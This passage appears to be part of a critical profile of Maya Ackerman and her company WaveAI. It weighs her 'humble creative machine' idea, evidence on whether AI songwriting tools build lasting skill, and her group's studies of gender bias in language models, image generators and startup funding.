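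### WaveAI's position in 2026

In early 2023, Ackerman told Music Business Worldwide that no software could yet write good lyrics from start to finish without a person, and that fully automatic vocal music was also out of reach. That soon changed, and programs such as Suno now produce finished recordings with singing and instruments. Georgia Tech's *Finding the Right Note* (2026) observes that making a song can be as simple as typing a prompt.

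This affects MelodyStudio most. ALYSIA was originally meant to help people who had words but no tune, and they now have an easier option. In Hypebot's *I Waited 30 Years to Hear My Songs* (2026), an article filed under Suno, a guest writer describes using AI to set thirty years of notebook lyrics to music. Someone like that could get a lead sheet from MelodyStudio, but would still have to find musicians or record the song alone. MelodyStudio makes more sense for people who want to compose and perform, or who need a tune they can easily change.

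Ackerman calls the step from written notes to sound "really meaningful", but smaller than the public believes. She also says that Suno has become more interactive because it discovered that its best users want to make music themselves. That supports her view of what users want, but if a program that makes whole songs also lets people work on the parts, WaveAI's products lose some of what sets them apart.

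University researchers are working on similar software. Gil Weinberg, who founded Georgia Tech's music technology centre, asks what is left for musicians if AI does the composing, and his group is developing songwriting tools that keep people involved. *CoLyricist* (2026) presents a lyric-writing assistant based on interviews with ten experienced lyricists. It can rework draft lyrics to fit a given melody, the reverse of what ALYSIA did. The researchers tested it with 16 people and had professionals judge the results. Under time pressure, beginners using the assistant wrote lyrics similar in quality to those of experienced writers. A test this small could easily have missed a real difference, but it was still more formal than ALYSIA's in 2016.

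Wellfound, a recruitment site for start-ups, lists WaveAI as having between one and ten employees. The site also gives it a "Top Investors" badge, meant for companies with significant investment from leading investors, but doesn't list the investors or the amount. There seems to be no public record of a funding round. By contrast, Mozart AI, a London music software company founded in 2025, announced a $6 million round in February 2026 and named the lead investor, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Informatics alumnus raises 6m*.

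WaveAI's revenue is also undocumented. Its subscription prices are public but its number of subscribers is not, so there is no sound way to estimate its income or tell whether it makes a profit.

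## Research and public argument on machines that make people more creative

As a researcher, Ackerman also defends the idea behind WaveAI's products, which is that creative software should make its users more creative, including when they aren't using it. She set this out in 2021 in *The Humble Creative Machine*, written with her WaveAI co-founder Cassion and with Anna Jordanous of the University of Kent. One of the paper's two main examples is WaveAI's LyricStudio. But the paper lists only Santa Clara University as Ackerman's and Cassion's affiliation, and a footnote attributes LyricStudio to "CC researchers" (computational creativity researchers) without naming them.

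### The machine as mentor

Cassion and colleagues objected that researchers in their field, which officially aims in part to help people be more creative, had spent a decade or two moving towards software that works more independently. They compared this change to adolescence, when people separate from their parents to form their own identity. Most people later begin to look after others. Similarly, a doctoral student starts out relying on a supervisor's ideas, becomes independent, and may end up supervising students and letting them take the spotlight. Cassion and colleagues argued that creative software was now good enough to become a mentor too.

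The analogy explains the word "humble", but it isn't evidence that software develops in the same order as people do, because a program's role depends on what its makers want. The authors partly allow for this by separating a program's creative abilities from the role it plays, so the same program could compose alone for one user and coach another.

They proposed four criteria:

- **Flexibility:** the software can do all of the work, none of it or anything in between. It can also simplify its suggestions, for example by offering a new poet plain language instead of elaborate metaphors.
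- **Learning and independence:** the software steps back as the user improves, either because it detects the improvement or because the user can turn the help down. Eventually the user doesn't need it.
- **Creativity:** the software's ideas are surprising, valuable and new, both to the software and to the person using it.
- **Ease of use:** complicated controls don't get in the way of learning.

Humble machines are meant to make users independent, unlike "casual creators", Compton and Mateas's term for programs that make creating things enjoyable for its own sake. A casual creator does most of the work. The user enjoys it but doesn't necessarily improve, and may come to depend on the program. Cassion and colleagues describe the two goals as "in some sense opposites".

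They thought no existing system fully matched their idea, and that LyricStudio only approximated it. They credited it with flexibility, useful new lines and a simple interface, but when discussing LyricStudio they didn't say whether it met the criterion of learning and independence. They did say that their other example, the improvisation program Impro-Visor, helps musicians improve by letting them practise without fear of embarrassment.

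The 2021 paper's main criticism of LyricStudio was that it could offer only one line at a time, when some beginners might need more. By 2023 Ackerman was presenting its inability to write a whole lyric as a deliberate way to keep people involved. That may be a sensible choice for a product, but it differs from the paper's ideal of a machine that can write the whole lyric but holds back when that helps the user.

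A company that charges for subscriptions also loses income when its customers learn to manage without the software, a problem the paper doesn't discuss.

### Whether users get better at writing alone

On Super Data Science Podcast's *SDS 943* (2025), Ackerman said that LyricStudio improves people's "pen and paper" songwriting and that the improvement lasts after they stop using it. The show notes for AI-Curious' *The Complicated Intersection of AI and Creativity, w/ Dr. Maya Ackerman* (2025) make the stronger claim that well-designed collaborative AI can "measurably" raise people's creative ability. Ackerman cited no study of LyricStudio's users on the first podcast, and the notes for the second don't mention any measurements.

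The claim is plausible, since songwriters who see many ways to finish a line may learn to consider more options. But they may also skip the part of songwriting that most needs practice if they can always ask for another line. To test the claim, researchers could collect unaided lyrics from a group of songwriters, then have a randomly chosen half use the tool for a few months while the others practise without it. Everyone would then write unaided again, and judges who didn't know who had used the tool would rate the results.

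Two studies from 2026 address a similar question but test it differently. McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, interviewed two of the researchers behind a Penn State experiment that compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot. The researchers assigned partners at random. Partners took turns thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick, and wrote stories together.

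The human pairs came up with about 10 uses per object and the people with a chatbot about 12. The chatbot's ideas at first seemed more original, but they were about four times as long, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. The human pairs' ideas were more varied, and increasingly so as the work went on. The similarity of the chatbot's ideas only partly explains this, because people's own ideas were also less varied with a chatbot than with another person.

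The result concerns what people do while working with a chatbot. The researchers described no later test of the same people working alone, so the effect could end with the session. One of the researchers, Clin Lai, suggested that people may have been less engaged when working with AI. If so, they may also have learned less, but the experiment can't show that. The results fit Ackerman's complaint that general chatbots favour expected answers. A tool designed to give unusual suggestions might do better, but the experiment didn't include one.

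The *CoLyricist* study is closer to songwriting but even less informative about lasting skill. The eight beginners and eight experienced hobbyists had 25 minutes for each set of lyrics, and all of them used the tool throughout. The two groups' lyrics were similar in quality, perhaps because the tool helped the beginners catch up, or perhaps because the task was too short for experience to matter much. There is no way to tell without lyrics written unaided, which the researchers recommend collecting in future.

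The researchers also recorded how people used the tool. In a song with eight phrases, beginners accepted the wording that the tool had fitted to the melody unchanged for an average of 5.19 phrases, compared with 2.79 for hobbyists. One beginner's song got low marks for how well the words fitted the melody, and many of the faults were in lines that the beginner had edited. The tool seems to have supplied a skill that this person hadn't yet learned.

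The researchers suggest that future tools should explain how to improve a line instead of only replacing it. They cite a prose tool whose feedback improved its users' writing skills. Such explanations would bring a lyric tool closer to the mentor that Ackerman and her co-authors had in mind. Ackerman says LyricStudio teaches people through repeated exposure to its suggestions, and she doesn't mention explanations.

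### A wider audience

Ackerman was discussing ALYSIA on a technology podcast by 2018. In 2022, Santa Clara University's *Can AI Be Sexist?* presented her group's research on gender bias to general readers. Early in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, the music press was asking her about the future of songwriting. Ackerman's page for her book lists undated talks at places including the United Nations, Microsoft, Google, Oxford and Stanford.

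Wiley published Ackerman's book, *Creative Machines: AI, Art & Us*, in October 2025. The 224-page book covers the history of creative software, what it can and can't do, and how it might help people instead of replacing them. Several podcast interviews came out around the same time. The title of her National Academy of Sciences lecture a few months later came from the idea in the 2021 paper.

In the 2021 paper, a humble machine was supposed to make itself unnecessary. Jeffs (2025), in *AI, Theory of Mind, and the Rise of Humble Creative Machines*, introduces the idea as AI that "enhances human creativity while keeping artists in control". This is less demanding, because an artist can fully control a program and still be unable to write a verse without it.

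### Are machines already creative?

Ackerman calls it "undeniable" that systems such as Suno and the image generator Midjourney are creative, because she thinks people should judge the product separately from the process behind it. She thinks people who refuse to do this swing between the mistakes of denying that machines are creative at all and expecting them to replace every artist.

Her main historical example is David Cope, a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who in the 1980s began writing a program that composed in the style of Bach, Vivaldi and others. As Ackerman tells it, people loved the music until they heard that a machine had written it, and then claimed they had known all along. In a later listening test, people couldn't tell the program's music from Bach's.

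The written summary on the Super Data Science Podcast page, however, dates the test to 2001 and says that listeners rated the machine's pieces lower than human ones only when they knew which were which. Failing to identify the composer suggests that the program imitated a style well, while lower ratings for pieces known to be a machine's suggest prejudice against machines. Cope may have found both, but Ackerman's account and the summary don't support each other. Neither gives the number of listeners or their scores. The podcast's introduction also says that listeners have been unable to tell the difference since the 1980s, but if the summary's date is right, the program dates from that decade and the test does not.

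Even a well-documented test of this kind would not answer the objection that much of art's value lies in what making it does to the maker. Neuroscience News' *Why AI Cannot Replace the Transformative Power of Human Creativity* (2026) summarises a version of this argument by Amit Zoran of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He argues that a painter who spends years learning the craft also learns to see differently, and that AI now lets people produce sophisticated work without going through that change. He accepts that the work can be impressive.

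Ackerman had answered a similar objection a year earlier. She agreed that most art has real emotion behind it and that this is a big reason people love it. But she said that professionals also finish commissions to a deadline whether or not they feel anything, and that a photographer friend had told her he invents the stories behind his pictures because galleries ask for them. She said that people who criticise a work for how it was made should be aware that they are criticising the process.

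This is a reasonable reply to people who say that a piece must be bad because a machine made it, but it doesn't address Zoran's objection, which is explicitly about the process. Ackerman's better reply is the humble creative machine, because software that teaches its users would help them grow as makers while they produce finished work. Zoran similarly suggests judging creative AI by whether it encourages curiosity and deeper perception. They mostly agree on this, but Ackerman's case then depends on evidence that her kind of software teaches people.

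Ackerman still makes music and art, and says she doesn't care whether machines can make music too. In November 2025 she said that people are "way more capable than machines are today". That view became much harder to defend as a general claim in 2026, when AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### Hallucination, oracles and control

Ackerman uses the word "hallucination" for any output that a mind or machine imagines instead of looking up, while people usually use it for a chatbot's false statements. She sees creative work as a search through a huge number of possibilities, and thinks machines are good at finding options that are unlikely but still good. She adds that people hallucinate too, because the brain constantly predicts what it is about to perceive, and she recommends the neuroscientist Anil Seth's work on this.

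The argument fits songwriting, where the writer can ignore a strange line, but it is less reassuring when someone wants a fact. Ackerman accepts that the extra layers companies add to make their models more accurate are valuable, so she isn't asking for every system to be as imaginative as possible.

Ackerman worries most about people treating AI as an all-knowing oracle. She blames science fiction for this expectation and says no system will ever meet it, however it works. She thinks "some level of doubt" would prevent much of the harm from misinformation and bad personal advice. That seems right when someone reads an answer and decides what to do with it, but doubt offers less protection when software acts on its own before anyone has seen its output.

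Ackerman links the design of AI as an oracle to financial incentives. She says investors tend to pick a profession and try to replace it, while tools that help people get too little funding. Large companies want to replace web search, so they train chatbots to give the safest answer. She argues that they could easily do otherwise, since WaveAI built a more adventurous system with an original team of three. She has an obvious interest in this argument because she heads a company that makes tools to help people. Her evidence is also mixed, because her example of a product that succeeded by letting people collaborate with it is ChatGPT, which she also criticises as an oracle.

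Ackerman also thinks that developers have limited control over what they build. She compares training a large model to having a child, because the makers influence the result but can't dictate it. One of her own examples shows that developers can still correct a particular mistake once someone points it out, though finding all the others in advance is harder. When she asked Midjourney for a picture of Hanukkah, it produced a German Christmas tree, and the company fixed the problem after she published this.

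Ackerman also finds such mistakes informative. She borrows the psychologist Carl Jung's idea that people share a layer of the mind, and describes a large model as the shared assumptions of Western culture in a form that anyone can question.

### Gender bias in models and in startup funding

Ackerman's group at Santa Clara has studied one of these assumptions, brilliance bias, which is the belief that exceptional intelligence is a male trait. Psychologists have found it in children from about the age of six. In *Brilliance Bias in GPT-3*, Shihadeh, Ackerman and colleagues (2022) had two OpenAI models each write 3,200 stories about characters described as brilliant, a genius, super smart or a brainiac. Half the characters were women and half were men, and the researchers compared the adjectives and verbs the models used for each group.

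They scored how strongly each word was associated with each group, with positive numbers for a stronger association. In stories by InstructGPT, the newer model, "successful" scored 0.312 for men and −0.818 for women. Forms of "outsmart", however, had positive scores for women. The pattern across related words is more convincing than any single word. The 15 words most associated with men included "created", "invented", "tinkering" and "developed", while the first word about inventing on the women's list came 21st.

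Juliana Shihadeh, Ackerman's doctoral student, found similar results for images. *Gender Bias and CC* (Shihadeh, 2023) reports that four image generators showed geniuses as men more often than as women. Unlike the other three, Craiyon produced more men for the plain word "person" than for phrases such as "genius person". A researcher who tested only "genius" might conclude that Craiyon associates genius with men, when it draws men by default.

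Shihadeh (2026) adds a test in *Brilliance Bias in Generative AI*, a thesis that Ackerman supervised. Shihadeh gave Midjourney a picture of a woman and an occupation such as "professor". Midjourney tended to make her face more masculine for jobs associated with high intelligence.

These studies support Ackerman's claim that models reproduce a common prejudice. She also says that models often amplify it, which is harder to show. Researchers would have to give people the same prompts and find that their answers were less biased than the models'.

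The group's study of startup funding, *Investors Embrace Gender Diversity, Not Female CEOs* (Cassion, Qian and colleagues, 2021), looked for bias in investors' decisions using data on 48,676 companies listed on Crunchbase, a business database. Companies founded only by men had raised 31 times as much in total as those founded only by women, but there were about 11 times as many of them, so they had raised about 2.8 times as much per company. In North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, mixed teams with a male chief executive raised more on average than all-male teams, while mixed teams led by women raised less than both.

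The difference per company is large, but it doesn't directly measure bias. For instance, the averages don't account for a company's age, and newer companies have had less time to raise money.

The paper claims that the chief executive's gender is the main factor in whether a startup gets a major investment. The researchers trained several models to predict this from facts about the founders, such as their universities and previous companies, and gender was the most important input in two of them. But on worldwide data, all the models scored between 52.7 and 53.8 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. Gender was therefore the strongest of several weak predictors, a much weaker finding than the paper claims.

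Cassion and colleagues recommend creating investment funds for companies with female chief executives, especially mixed teams led by women. Cassion and Ackerman's company, WaveAI, would qualify for such funds.
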